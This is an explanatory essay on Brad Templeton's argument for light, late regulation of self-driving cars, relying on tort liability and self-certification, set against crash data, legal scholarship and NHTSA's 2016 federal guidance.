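# Brad Templeton on how to regulate autonomous vehicles

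## Why Templeton wants safety rules to come late

Brad Templeton is a Canadian software developer, entrepreneur and writer who has argued since the early 2010s that governments should wait before writing detailed safety rules for self-driving cars. He calls these vehicles robocars, a term that includes cars driving with nobody inside. Templeton dates his move into the field to 2007. He worked on Google's self-driving car team in its early years, later advised the start-ups Zoox, Cruise, Otto and Quanergy, and works with the delivery-robot company Starship. He also founded ClariNet, an early internet business, and spent two decades on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group that now lists him as Chairman Emeritus. At the end of his main essay on regulation, he disclosed that Google, including its car team, had been a consulting client, that he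 had done limited work for some car companies, and that he was involved with a few small start-ups in the field. Such businesses stood to gain from lighter rules, which is a good reason to check his premises but does not make them false.

### How the United States regulates cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets standards for how makers build vehicles and can order recalls. Its standards require every new car to have seat belts, airbags and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The states license drivers, write the traffic code and decide who may use the roads. Federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Robocars fit this division badly because the driver is part of the vehicle. In practice the states acted first, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles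 (the California DMV) came to issue permits for testing and deployment.

Templeton wants to rely on self-certification and tort liability instead of specific early rules. Under self-certification, a carmaker declares that its vehicle meets the required standards and is held responsible if that is false. No federal inspector approves a new model before it goes on sale. Under the alternative, pre-market approval, nobody may sell or use a product until an agency approves it, as with new medicines. Tort liability, the legal duty to pay for harm caused by one's fault or defective product, backs up the standards.

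When Google began testing on public roads in 2009, nothing in this system dealt specifically with computer drivers. The company examined the California Vehicle Code and found nothing that prohibited testing.

### The case against early rules

By 2015 that silence was ending. Nevada had told its motor vehicle department to write regulations, several states had followed, and NHTSA had published a classification of automation levels with advice on how to regulate them. In *Regulating Robocar Safety*, Templeton responded to the common intuition that a government should certify such cars before they reach the road. He announced the essay on 4 March 2015 in *Issues in regulating robocars, and the case for a light hand*, on the robotics news site Robohub.

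Templeton points out that car makers developed and sold seat belts, airbags, crumple zones, anti-lock brakes and stability control for years, in some cases decades, before any rule required them. When the rules came, they usually left the design alone and ordered the remaining makers to start fitting the device. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and automatic braking before a collision were both on sale in 2015 with no specific regulation. Templeton concludes that regulators normally use force only after they establish that an industry has a pattern of doing something dangerous, and then that it will carry on unless someone forces it to stop. He argues that imagining what makers might do wrong and forbidding it in advance would depart from past practice.

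Templeton next argues that a standards committee can write down what engineers already do well but struggles to specify what they haven't yet thought of. He cites the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards and asks for "rough consensus and running code" before it will consider one. Safety standards are more conservative still. Each generation of software in this field replaces the last, so an early standard is likely to shut out the best safety method because nobody had invented it when the committee met.

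Templeton's example comes from Google's server rooms. The conventional view was that a critical internet service needed expensive "server grade" parts that rarely failed. Google instead bought cheap parts, expected them to fail, and had other machines take over when they did. Occasionally an employee went around with a list of dead drives and replaced them. Templeton imagines a certifier inspecting this facility under a specification that requires certified drives with a mean time between failures of more than a million hours. Google's designer admits that its drives are uncertified and last under 100,000. After studying the design, the certifier concedes that it should survive a drive failure, but still can't sign because the specification requires the certified drive and the certifier would be responsible. Both agree that the specification should change, but the committee can't consider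 it until next March, and the designer is ready to deploy today. The certifier asks whether Google could switch to the approved drives.

A calculation that is not in the essay shows how the cheap design can be more reliable. A drive that lasts 100,000 hours on average has about a 0.024% chance of failing on any given day, and the certified drive has about a 0.0024% chance. If two cheap drives hold the same data and a failed drive is replaced within the day, the chance of losing both on the same day is 0.024% of 0.024%, or about 1/400 of the chance of losing the single certified drive. Templeton thinks robocars may also use systems designed to handle failed parts, with backups that bring the car to safety.

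The calculation holds only if the two drives fail independently. Two computers running the same faulty program will fail together, so the analogy is weaker for software than for hardware. A car at speed also cannot wait for someone to come and repair it. The imaginary specification is a prescriptive rule, one that states how to build the product, so the analogy does not count against functional standards, which state the required result and leave the method to the maker. Google's facility would have passed a standard that asked only for a given level of reliability. Templeton himself accepts functional standards. If he wants even those to come late for robocars, he has to rely on his further premise that in 2015 nobody knew how to measure whether a robocar met them.

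Templeton concluded that regulators were at least a decade from working out how to test safety, and might never catch up. By his figures, an American driver has an accident of any kind, counting unreported parking dents, about once in 250,000 miles, and a death occurs about once in two million hours of driving. No regulator can ask a company to drive for ten million hours and count the deaths each time it updates its software. Google had last reported about 80,000 miles between necessary interventions by its safety drivers, well short of the human record. Counting small errors does not help much either, because robocars make different ones from people. They never look down at a phone, but they may briefly lose track of where the lane is. Developers could simulate very large numbers of miles overnight, but they used test systems of their own design, and no outside certifier could easily repeat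 the tests for every release.

A mistaken ban is also politically hard to undo. If a politician lifts a ban on empty cars and one then hurts somebody, the politician takes the blame, which would have fallen on the maker if no law had mentioned such cars. Few politicians will take that risk. The ban also prevents the road experience that would justify lifting it. Lawmakers can even ban vehicles unintentionally. In *Governments, the Law and Robocars*, a companion piece of advice to officials, Templeton points out that a testing rule requiring a human in the vehicle outlaws a suitcase-sized delivery robot, which is too small to carry one. In Europe, the Vienna convention on road traffic appeared to demand a human driver, so car companies obtained an amendment to suit their own projects, which kept a person at the wheel. Templeton reads the new text as banning unmanned cars more clearly than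 the old one did.

Templeton also complains that regulation favors large firms. Companies with legal departments can handle permits, paperwork and insurance bonds, which some proposals set as high as $5 million, while a small entrepreneur may be unable to buy such a bond at all. He says large firms sometimes encourage regulation for this reason. More charitably, he adds, they shape the rules around their own plans and exclude other approaches by accident. He admits that tinkerers fear lawsuits least because they have little to lose, so the deterrent he relies on is weakest where he most wants the rules relaxed. He answers that a few tinkerers can do only a little harm compared with millions of reckless drivers. That may be true of the total harm, but it doesn't help a person whom a tinkerer's car runs over.

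His last argument is that political systems will tolerate many deaths through inaction to avoid a few for which someone is to blame. Road crashes killed about 1.2 million people a year worldwide when he wrote. If robocars prevent many of those deaths, a rule that holds them back lets people die, but no court or newspaper can identify who would have been saved. A person injured by a robocar can be identified and can sue.

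### Are driver-assistance features a fair precedent?

The history supports Templeton in that regulators have usually waited to see a safety device work before requiring it, but it is much less clear that the devices on his list resemble a robocar. A seat belt does nothing until the car stops suddenly, and adaptive cruise control leaves a licensed driver in the seat. A human kept driving while the market tried these devices out, which was a large part of why nobody urgently needed a rule. An empty car lacks that safeguard. Templeton relies on the same safeguard in his advice to governments, where he argues that testing is probably already legal in many places because a safety driver watches the road and carries out a driver's duties. That argument applies only to supervised prototypes, and he says in the same piece that the true value lies in unmanned vehicles.

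Driver assistance also relies on human attention, so its safety record, good or bad, is a poor guide to how safe driverless cars will be. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private research body, separates Level 2 systems, which steer and brake while a person must stay alert, from Level 4 systems, which do all the driving under set conditions with no human supervision. Supervising a Level 2 car is monotonous, attention drifts, and many drivers trust the technology too much. A robotaxi, a self-driving car that carries paying passengers as part of a company's fleet, has no driver whose attention can drift.

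Robocars also endanger pedestrians, who have not agreed to the risk, whereas someone who bought an early airbag mainly risked their own safety. In 2015 Templeton wrote that robocars had harmed nobody in more than a million miles of testing. Since then, an Uber development vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path in 2023. His reply to this sort of worry was that society already lets teenagers drive after a short test, and punishes drunk drivers afterwards instead of fitting every car with a breath test. This has some force as a point about consistency, but the teenager's test is itself a form of approval in advance, and a teenager's bad habit does not spread overnight to a thousand other cars, as a bad software release can.

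Regulating seat belts late also led to deaths, among people whose cars had no belts in the years between the belt's invention and the rule requiring it. Those deaths were as invisible as the ones Templeton attributes to early regulation.

### Does delay cost lives?

Whether waiting kills people depends on how robocars compare with the drivers they replace. Suppose people crash *h* times per million miles and robocars *r* times. A rule delays robocars by *D* years, then lowers their crash rate from *r* to *r′* for the following *T* years. If the mileage is the same every year, the rule prevents more crashes than it causes when

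*T* × (*r* − *r′*) > *D* × (*h* − *r*).

Templeton's argument depends on *h* being well above *r*. If robocars are the worse drivers, the right-hand side turns negative and the delay itself is a benefit. In 2015 he was forecasting that robocars would be much safer, and his only direct evidence was from a small fleet with safety drivers aboard.

The best evidence now concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's car project. The most thorough independent comparison with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS-supported preprint. It uses the crash reports that NHTSA has required of automated-vehicle companies since 2021 under its Standing General Order. These include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report to the police, so the researchers read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident.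 Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 159 met or might have met that standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The researchers compared their crashes with police-reported crashes by human drivers over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways for both.

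Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40 for the ratio of the two rates. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. By city, the gap was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did 3% worse than human drivers, based on two crashes.

At those rates, the inequality implies that a rule that held back such a fleet for one year and then halved its crash rate would need a little over four years to make up the loss. This calculation assumes constant mileage, which favors Templeton's argument. Waymo drove about a third of a million driverless miles in the 2021 data and 40 million in 2024, so a year's pause at the start would have directly led to roughly one extra crash. Delay would lead to many more crashes if it also pushed back every later year of growth. Templeton assumes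 that it would, but this is hard to verify.

Waymo announced the results of its own, larger comparison on 24 September 2026 and called the data "unequivocal". The comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it reports a 95% reduction, or about 3 crashes compared with 58 expected at the human rate.

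The direction of the effect is now hard to dispute, but its size depends heavily on the human baseline. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues, backed by IIHS, used 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo used 6.71, more than five times as many. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive, which tend to be denser and more dangerous, and adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues took the whole urban area, including Oakland, and made no allowance for unreported crashes. Both choices are defensible. Neither comparison adjusts for time of day, and both compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones.

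A stricter test would compare robotaxis with people driving new cars, since a new car with driver assistance may be the real alternative to a robotaxi. Waymo also published an insurance study that made this comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims, nearly as large as the gap with drivers in general.

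Driving skill doesn't explain all of the injury figure, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty and had no occupant to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28% of driverless vehicles' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human-driven vehicles' crashes. The share rose to 44% for driverless vehicles with someone aboard, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Teoh and colleagues allow that having fewer people in harm's way is still a benefit, but they note that robotaxis could cancel it by adding traffic.

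Templeton's argument is about deaths, and the independent study provides very little evidence on deaths alone. It recorded no fatal crashes for any of the companies, but at the human rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced only about one. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of recording none over that distance. Waymo's larger count combines deaths with serious injuries.

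Some critics reject this kind of accounting. In December 2025 the security writer Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quoted a co-author of the book *Driving Intelligence*, who argued that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a trial by saying that the patients would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier also cited a neurosurgeon's argument that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works overwhelmingly well, and that robocars have reached that point. Both arguments overstate how much the comparison with medicine helps or hurts Templeton's case. Investigators do not halt a trial merely because patients die; they look at whether more die with the treatment than without it. But they also need permission before they start, and the patients have consented.

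The crash data therefore support a claim only about Waymo's mature system in the places where it runs. Other operators do not publish the mileage needed to check their systems. Much of Waymo's driving also took place under California's permit rules, and nobody can say how the same cars would have done without those rules.

### The ten-year estimate

Templeton's decade ended in 2025, and his pessimism about testing looks fairly sound. Researchers have since agreed on a checklist for comparing crash records after deployment, and Waymo reports that the checklist is on its way to becoming an international standard. But *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper whose abstract Schneier reprints, estimated that such comparisons need hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, far too many to drive before release. Waymo still relies on a safety case that it writes itself to decide whether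 to put a new version on the road.

Even the backward-looking method is fragile. Teoh and colleagues call their reading of narratives unsustainable as fleets grow, and they could calculate a rate for Waymo only because the company volunteers its mileage. They want the government to make every operator report miles by month and location. That would be a fairly early rule, but it would not dictate how cars are built. Templeton's own procedure seems to need it, because regulators who must first establish that an industry is doing something dangerous can make little progress without knowing how many miles its cars have driven.

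## Liability and self-certification in place of specific rules

Until regulators have that kind of evidence, Templeton wants to rely on tort liability to keep makers careful. In 2015 he thought the existing law was strong enough and, given the size of some American jury awards, perhaps too strong. In *An alternative to specific regulations for robocars* (Robohub, 2 June 2016), he suggested making it stricter for a while. When a robocar system is at fault in a crash, the damages would be twice what a human driver would owe for a similar crash.

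Templeton meant the doubled damages as a political bargain. Many people were afraid of robots and wanted the government to protect them, and officials were already planning the early rules that he opposed. Doubling damages would show the public that makers had to meet a higher standard, while engineers could still choose their own methods.

### How the doubling would work

The proposal assumes that whoever makes the car or its driving system pays for crashes by default. Templeton thought it "could never be any other way", since few people would ride in an Uber if they had to pay for crashes they didn't cause. Volvo, Mercedes and Google had already accepted responsibility. In *Anatomy of a Robocar Accident*, his longest treatment of the subject, he predicts that lawyers will sue everybody in the early cases. He thinks the amount matters more than who pays it, because car buyers bear the cost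 in the end, through their insurance premiums or the price of the car.

The law is less settled than he implied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that no comprehensive federal statute addresses who is liable, which leaves the question to state law and ordinary tort doctrine. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Fortune in 2020 that the answer would be "It depends". He recalled that in the 1930s and 1940s some people hit by taxis tried to sue the passengers, but courts rejected this approach. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, thinks passengers still have reason to worry, especially if they are drunk. According to Gazetteer SF's *Robotaxis promise safety, but legal experts warn of liability risks*, researchers want federal law to protect passengers explicitly.

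Templeton also expects robocar makers to fix defects more readily than carmakers have. He attributes General Motors' failure over a faulty ignition switch to the huge cost of replacing a part in every car to prevent a very rare accident. Nearly all robocar defects will be in software, and a maker can send out a finished correction over the air for almost nothing.

The maker has to decide what the cars should do while it finishes the correction. Smith and Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, describe three options in *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026). The maker can update the software at once and risk a new fault, suspend or restrict the cars and leave people without transport, or do nothing and risk a crash. Templeton opposes routine shutdowns because a fleet that stopped several times a year would lose its customers, though he accepts them for serious risks. A cheap recall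 may also fail to solve the problem. Waymo recalled its software over illegal driving around school buses, but the violations continued, according to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*.

The doubling rule would not apply to punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the victim's loss. This is probably because the rule can only double a cost already known from crashes caused by human drivers. Insurers know roughly what a broken leg costs when a driver causes it, but a punitive award depends on how angry the jury is about a company's conduct.

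Templeton would reduce the multiplier over time and guessed that it would disappear after about a decade. He reasoned that founders expect a bold venture to cost extra at the start. But doubled damages make it harder for small firms to enter the market, and he didn't want that barrier to last.

### What a mile would cost

Templeton put the average cost of human crashes, as drivers pay it through their premiums, at about 6 cents a mile. Let *f* be the number of crashes a robocar system causes per mile, as a fraction of the human figure, and let *k* be the cost of each crash compared with a human one. The maker then pays

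6 × *f* × *k* cents a mile,

and breaks even with human drivers when *f* × *k* = 1. Doubling sets *k* at 2, so *f* has to be one half. In other words, a system whose crashes would cost 3 cents a mile under ordinary damages costs its maker 6 cents under the rule.

In his 2015 essay, Templeton raised the opposite worry. He imagined robocars that cut accidents by 90% but cost 20 times as much per accident, which would make them twice as expensive to insure as human drivers. His analysis of accidents gives a milder case, in which robocars crash a third as often but each crash costs four times as much. Crashes cost more because makers fix each fault after it appears, so every new crash has a new cause that lawyers and programmers must investigate from scratch.

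| Case | Crashes (*f*) | Cost per crash (*k*) | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1 | 1 | 6 cents |
| 40% fewer crashes, doubled damages | 0.6 | 2 | 7.2 cents |
| Half the crashes, doubled damages | 0.5 | 2 | 6 cents |
| 90% fewer crashes, doubled damages | 0.1 | 2 | 1.2 cents |
| A third of the crashes, costly trials | 0.33 | 4 | 8 cents |
| 90% fewer crashes, awards 20 times larger | 0.1 | 20 | 12 cents |

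A car with 40% fewer crashes would save lives, but under the doubling rule it would cost more to insure than a human driver. If that kept it off the road, people would die from the delay, which is Templeton's own complaint about regulation. A robotaxi company saves a driver's wages, though, so an extra cent a mile might not stop it. The required level of safety would fall as the technology matured and the multiplier shrank. With a multiplier of 1.5, a maker would need to cut crash costs by only a third, and with no multiplier it would only have to match human drivers. The scheme therefore makes more sense as a way to win public trust early on than as a long-term safety policy.

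Premiums are an imperfect measure too. A driver who falls asleep and hits a tree can't sue herself, but a robocar's passenger can sue its maker for the same crash. Templeton recognizes that makers will therefore face claims with no equivalent today. He also suspects that some juries will side with human drivers who were at fault, so makers would pay for crashes that better software can't prevent.

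So far, crash frequency has been close to his hopeful assumption. Fortune (2025) reported that the insurance study Waymo commissioned from Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for its cars than for human-driven cars in general. With that few claims, the average injury payment would have to be about 12 times the human figure for the total cost to be the same. But insurance is not yet cheap, and Fortune also reported that Goldman Sachs expected its cost to fall from around 50 cents a mile in 2025 to 23 cents in 2040. Even the lower figure is almost four times Templeton's 6 cents, although it may cover more than crash damages.

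### Why he would also accept a cap

Templeton can favor both a multiplier and a cap because he wants makers to know what a crash will cost them. An insurer can price a known doubling of compensation, but struggles to price a small chance of an award that destroys the company. Taken literally, his rule is already a kind of cap, since fixing compensation at double the human level would rule out an award of 20 times that level.

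The separate cap would limit extreme damages unless a case involved some truly novel factor. Templeton saw no immediate need for it and would wait to see whether awards became excessive. His precedent is vaccines in the United States, which saved millions of lives. Nobody knew that a vaccine had saved them personally, but the few people harmed by vaccines could win large jury awards. Manufacturers were leaving the business until Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and set up systems for reporting injuries and compensating victims.

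This comparison is weaker than it looks because Congress was limiting lawsuits over vaccines, which the Food and Drug Administration must license before a company can sell them. Templeton wants no such approval for robocars, and a cap on damages would weaken the main check he leaves in place. A cap would also do little to reduce the cost of long trials.

A verdict against Tesla in August 2025 gives some idea of the sums involved. The driver in a fatal crash had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The trial judge later upheld the verdict. Templeton had expected blame for crashes in supervised cars to fall squarely on drivers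 who ignored the warnings. Even if his rule had applied to such a car, doubling the compensation would have added about $42 million, far less than the punitive award, which the rule would not change. He expects punitive awards to be rare, but they are mostly what he has in mind when he fears ruinous verdicts, so he would need the separate cap to cover them.

### Self-certification and functional standards

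Templeton argues that self-certification strengthens liability. A maker that declares it has tested a car and that the car meets the listed requirements is liable both for an unsafe car and for a false declaration. A company that keeps certifying falsely can lose its whole business. He also says that governments and independent laboratories usually lack the skills to evaluate a product properly, even when the technology is fairly stable, and that governments don't want the blame if they approve something dangerous. In *50 different state regulations for robocars is not a bad idea*, he called the tort system the best approach for now, even though it differs in every state.

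The requirements should be functional standards. For example, a regulator would require that a product not cause fires, without specifying which flame retardant to use. For software, the regulator would specify what the program must do and how often it may fail.

A false declaration adds to liability only if someone can show that it was false, and Templeton's pessimism about testing suggests that this would be hard. *Regulating Driving Automation Safety* (Wansley, 2024) explains that conventional safety standards test a technology in a controlled environment, whereas regulators need to see how an automated system copes with unpredictable situations on real roads. A maker could therefore in good faith certify a failure rate that nobody could check before release. Self-certification works better for physical equipment that an inspector can examine, and NHTSA can still challenge a maker afterwards.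 *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports that it is doing so with Tesla's Cybercab.

European governments use pre-market approval instead, though Smith and Wansley think people often overstate the difference. They describe a 2022 United Nations resolution on road safety that referred to taking scientific evidence into account when introducing new technology. The American delegation took this to mean that regulation should come after real-world data, while the Europeans thought it meant regulation should come first.

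When a problem does appear, Templeton would have officials first bring the companies together, openly, and ask for a change. This is feasible because only a modest number of teams will build robocars. If the companies refuse, officials can threaten a rule or write one.

### Proving fault

Templeton argues that the fear of paying damages encourages developers to be careful before anyone is hurt, and says that every developer he had met at a large organization was extremely focused on safety. Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, which killed Elaine Herzberg, is evidence against his argument, because Uber was a large company with a great deal to lose. Smith and Wansley recount that Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, while the safety driver was distracted by a phone. They think Arizona's permissive approach may have contributed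 to the crash. In a discussion that Harvard Law School reported, a speaker named Fagan described Arizonans as willing to accept fewer regulations and "rely on liability".

Victims also have to prove that the software was at fault. Templeton expects this to be easier than in ordinary crashes, because a robocar records its surroundings in every direction and engineers can replay what the software did. If a maker sees from the logs that its car was at fault, it will probably offer a reasonable settlement. Machine learning complicates this, because a system trained on examples may fail without anyone knowing exactly why. Templeton thinks the law can handle such failures because it requires reasonable care, not perfection. A maker would still be liable for inadequate training or testing.

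But the maker holds the logs, and Smith and Wansley note that companies generally decide which data to keep, and may do so strategically if no law requires otherwise. In his *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), written for a US Senate committee, Smith says that Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data about the crash in its case. He says it acknowledged having the data on its own servers only after an independent expert had recovered them from the car. Doubled damages would give a maker even more reason to withhold such evidence, so Templeton's proposal would work better with a rule on keeping and disclosing crash data.

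Templeton concedes that liability is weakest against firms with little money. If a start-up has $1 million and no insurance, it can't pay $5 million in damages, and raising the damages to $10 million would make no difference. Compulsory insurance would help victims if small firms could buy it. Templeton suggests that the government might provide the insurance. That would protect victims but weaken the deterrent further unless the premiums reflected the risk.

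### Companies that lie

In October 2016, in the comments under *Critique of NHTSA's newly released regulations* (2016), a reader of Templeton's blog raised the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company had programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. The reader doubted that large companies would adopt good practices without regulation when liability was at stake. Templeton accepted that liability might not be enough, but answered that regulations fail too, since Volkswagen had deliberately got around existing emissions rules. He also thought safety was different, because robocar makers would insure themselves and pay for their own crashes, so they would be "lying to themselves" if they lied about safety.

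This is a reasonable answer to a robocar maker that fools itself about its crash rate, because the company will pay for the crashes. Volkswagen's pollution, by contrast, harmed strangers who mostly never claimed damages. The argument doesn't cover a company that knows the truth after a crash and hides it from the people entitled to compensation. Smith cites Tesla's missing data and Cruise's failure to tell regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian. He calls lying about safety data a betrayal of victims, the public and the rest of the industry, and writes that dishonest companies "do not belong on our roads".

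Some victims can't sue in court. Smith points out that the victims in the Tesla case could do so only because they were not Tesla customers and so had not signed contracts requiring private arbitration. Robotaxi companies can put the same clause in their terms of service. Templeton specifically wanted passengers to receive doubled damages, but a passenger bound by such a clause could not take the claim to a jury, and the public might never learn of a pattern of similar crashes.

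### What legal scholars would change

Templeton's approach also depends on federal law leaving people free to sue. Under the vehicle safety act of 1966, a maker can be liable for an injury even if its product met every federal standard. Smith explains that the Supreme Court has still blocked some claims. It ruled against a crash victim whose car had no airbag, because the federal standard let makers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. In a later case it allowed a suit over a missing lap-and-shoulder belt, although the standard also gave makers a choice there. A standard that lets the maker choose the method, as Templeton wants, could therefore protect the maker from lawsuits over that choice.

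Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in automated vehicle safety, agrees with Templeton about using liability now, but for nearly opposite reasons. In *A Liability-Based Regulatory Framework for Vehicle Automation Technology* (2023), he complains of reckless testing on public roads and of companies that let human drivers take the blame for automation failures. He favors state liability law because federal regulators can't investigate unsafe features as fast as companies release them. He thinks direct regulation will be necessary in the long term.

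Other scholars want regulators to learn from crashes more quickly than lawsuits allow. Fodouop (2023) proposes that NHTSA use the industry's own data and simulation tools to revise its standards after each crash. This would partly meet Templeton's objection that standards keep old methods in use, provided the agency could revise them quickly enough. Wansley would require crash reports for all new vehicles and use recalls to restrict where a dangerous system may operate until its developer writes safer code. For example, a company might have to keep its cars off certain roads, a much milder measure than the fleet-wide shutdowns Templeton fears.

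Smith and Wansley also challenge his assumption that lawmakers can always add rules later. A few fleet owners are easier to regulate than millions of private drivers, and the industry is not yet politically entrenched. They expect new requirements to become harder to impose as robotaxis grow popular, and they cite Uber, which expanded before cities could enforce their old rules or write new ones. Lawmakers would likewise have to enact doubled damages while the industry was still small enough to accept them.

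## Federal guidance and federal bills, 2016 to 2026

In September 2016, less than four months after Templeton proposed doubled damages as a substitute for early rules, NHTSA published a long plan for robocars, the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*. It contained advice for makers, a model policy for the states, a guide to NHTSA's existing powers, and a list of new powers Congress might give it.

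NHTSA's advice to makers was not binding ("This Guidance is not mandatory"), although Templeton called the document "regulations". Under self-certification, a company could already sell a conventionally designed robocar that met the ordinary safety standards.

### What NHTSA proposed in 2016

NHTSA asked each company to send it a letter, called a Safety Assessment, about every automated system it planned to use on public roads. The letter covered 15 areas, including cybersecurity, crash protection, data recording, the roads and weather the car could handle, what it would do when something failed, and "ethical considerations". For each area, a company official would sign next to one of three answers: the system met the guidance, the system did not meet the guidance, or the area did not apply. NHTSA wanted the letter at least four months before a company began road tests of a new automated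 feature, and another after any significant update. The request would take effect only after a paperwork review that federal law requires, and NHTSA planned to make the letters mandatory later.

Under the model state policy, states would keep their traditional responsibilities, including insurance and liability. NHTSA strongly encouraged them to leave regulating the performance of automated driving to the federal government.

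The possible new powers included pre-market approval, emergency orders to stop an imminent hazard, and larger exemptions from the safety standards. NHTSA wrote that it neither advocated nor opposed any of them. It acknowledged that pre-market approval would need a new statute and far more staff. It also said its first decisions would have to rely on engineering judgment, because it had no objective tests for most of what a robocar does. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft in this way, told NHTSA that they dealt with only a few manufacturers and rarely had to approve an entirely new airliner. Templeton had been alarmed since the summer, when Anthony Foxx, the transportation secretary, told a conference that the department would consider "pre-market regulation". The published text was more cautious than Foxx's remark, and its view of the difficulty of testing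 was close to Templeton's.

### Templeton's objections

In his first reaction, *Critique of NHTSA's newly released regulations*, Templeton called the document "too detailed by an order of magnitude". In *Detailed analysis of NHTSA robocar regulations*, one of a series of longer posts that followed, he conceded he had little against many of the individual items, since every serious developer already planned to do them. But he objected to writing the list at all in 2016 because teams might come to treat it as complete. NHTSA gave 28 examples of driving skills, such as navigating roundabouts and yielding to fire engines. In *NHTSA Regulations part 4*, Templeton argued that driving skills should stay unregulated until the technology was much further along. He suggested that the government could instead collect unusual road situations for developers to use as a reference.

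Templeton preferred a single safety target that developers could meet however they chose. Officials would count events such as drifting out of a lane, passing too close to another road user or hitting a person, multiply each by a factor for speed, and require a certain score. This is a functional standard, but someone would have to decide how many lane departures are as bad as one collision. The proposal also fits poorly with his 2015 argument that small errors are a weak guide to safety.

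Templeton also objected that NHTSA was abandoning its practice of regulating a technology only after its release. At the time, 18 months before Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, he did not believe any developer had been reckless enough to need restraining.

Templeton complained that any "best practices" written down in 2016 could only be existing practices. NHTSA itself warned that even forward-looking test procedures could quickly become "out-of-date, ineffectual and even obstructive", and suggested that some provisions might expire unless the agency renewed them. An expiry date would also help with Templeton's worry that no official dares to repeal a safety rule, because the rule would lapse without a repeal.

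#### How voluntary was it?

Templeton doubted that companies would feel free to ignore the guidance. A developer that openly declined an item and then had a crash would probably be in more trouble than if NHTSA had never offered the choice. A company that wanted to leave out the steering wheel would also need an exemption from the agency, and he doubted it would get one if it had not followed the guidance.

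Bryant Walker Smith agreed that the guidance would carry weight. Smith (2016), in *US Department of Transportation issues guidance for automated driving*, expected few developers to deviate from it and pointed out that courts might use it to decide how a reasonable developer should act. The Motor and Equipment Manufacturers Association, which represents parts makers, feared that the guidelines would become requirements in practice and that states would demand compliance before allowing tests, according to NHTSA's summary of a 2016 public meeting on the policy.

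NHTSA told states not to turn its guidance into law, but its model state policy recommended that companies applying for a state test permit certify that they followed the guidance. A state that copied the model would have made the "voluntary" guidance a condition of testing.

Smith nevertheless welcomed the assessments, especially the recommendation that companies share them. He thought NHTSA could not find all the answers itself, but could ask developers what they were doing, why they thought it was safe and why anyone should believe them. This would suit the unconventional engineers Templeton wants to protect, because they could explain an unusual design instead of following a standard. However, a signed letter is only the maker's own account, and NHTSA had no tests to check it.

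The four-month wait before trying a new feature on the road is harder to defend. Templeton said every team he knew revised its software constantly and would not wait that long. Developers using a neural network, a program that learns from examples, may not know they have added a capability until they test it.

#### Machine learning and ethics

Templeton thought NHTSA was demanding transparent algorithms, which seemed to rule out machine learning. He imagined a choice between a conventional system that everyone understands and a learned system that nobody fully understands but that has 60% as many accidents. He then asked what people should choose if it had 10% as many. In the comments under his first critique, he leaned towards the learned system on safety grounds but thought the government should not take a side yet.

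Templeton read the passage on transparency too broadly. NHTSA asked companies to be open about how they developed algorithms for resolving conflicts between safety, mobility and obedience to the law. It did not require a neural network's reasoning to be readable. He had better grounds for concern in the section on system safety, where NHTSA wanted companies to test each subsystem separately and document every design choice. In *NHTSA Regulations part 3*, he observed that a learned system may work only as a whole, with no separate parts to test.

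He also admitted in the comments that a system combining vision and decision-making might keep no record of how it classified the objects around it. This weakens his argument that robocar crashes will be easier to investigate than ordinary ones.

The section on ethics disturbed Templeton most. He took it to be about trolley problems, philosophers' puzzles in which someone must choose who dies. He thinks such choices are so rare on real roads that developers should spend almost no effort on them, and that delaying robocars until someone solves them would lead to more deaths.

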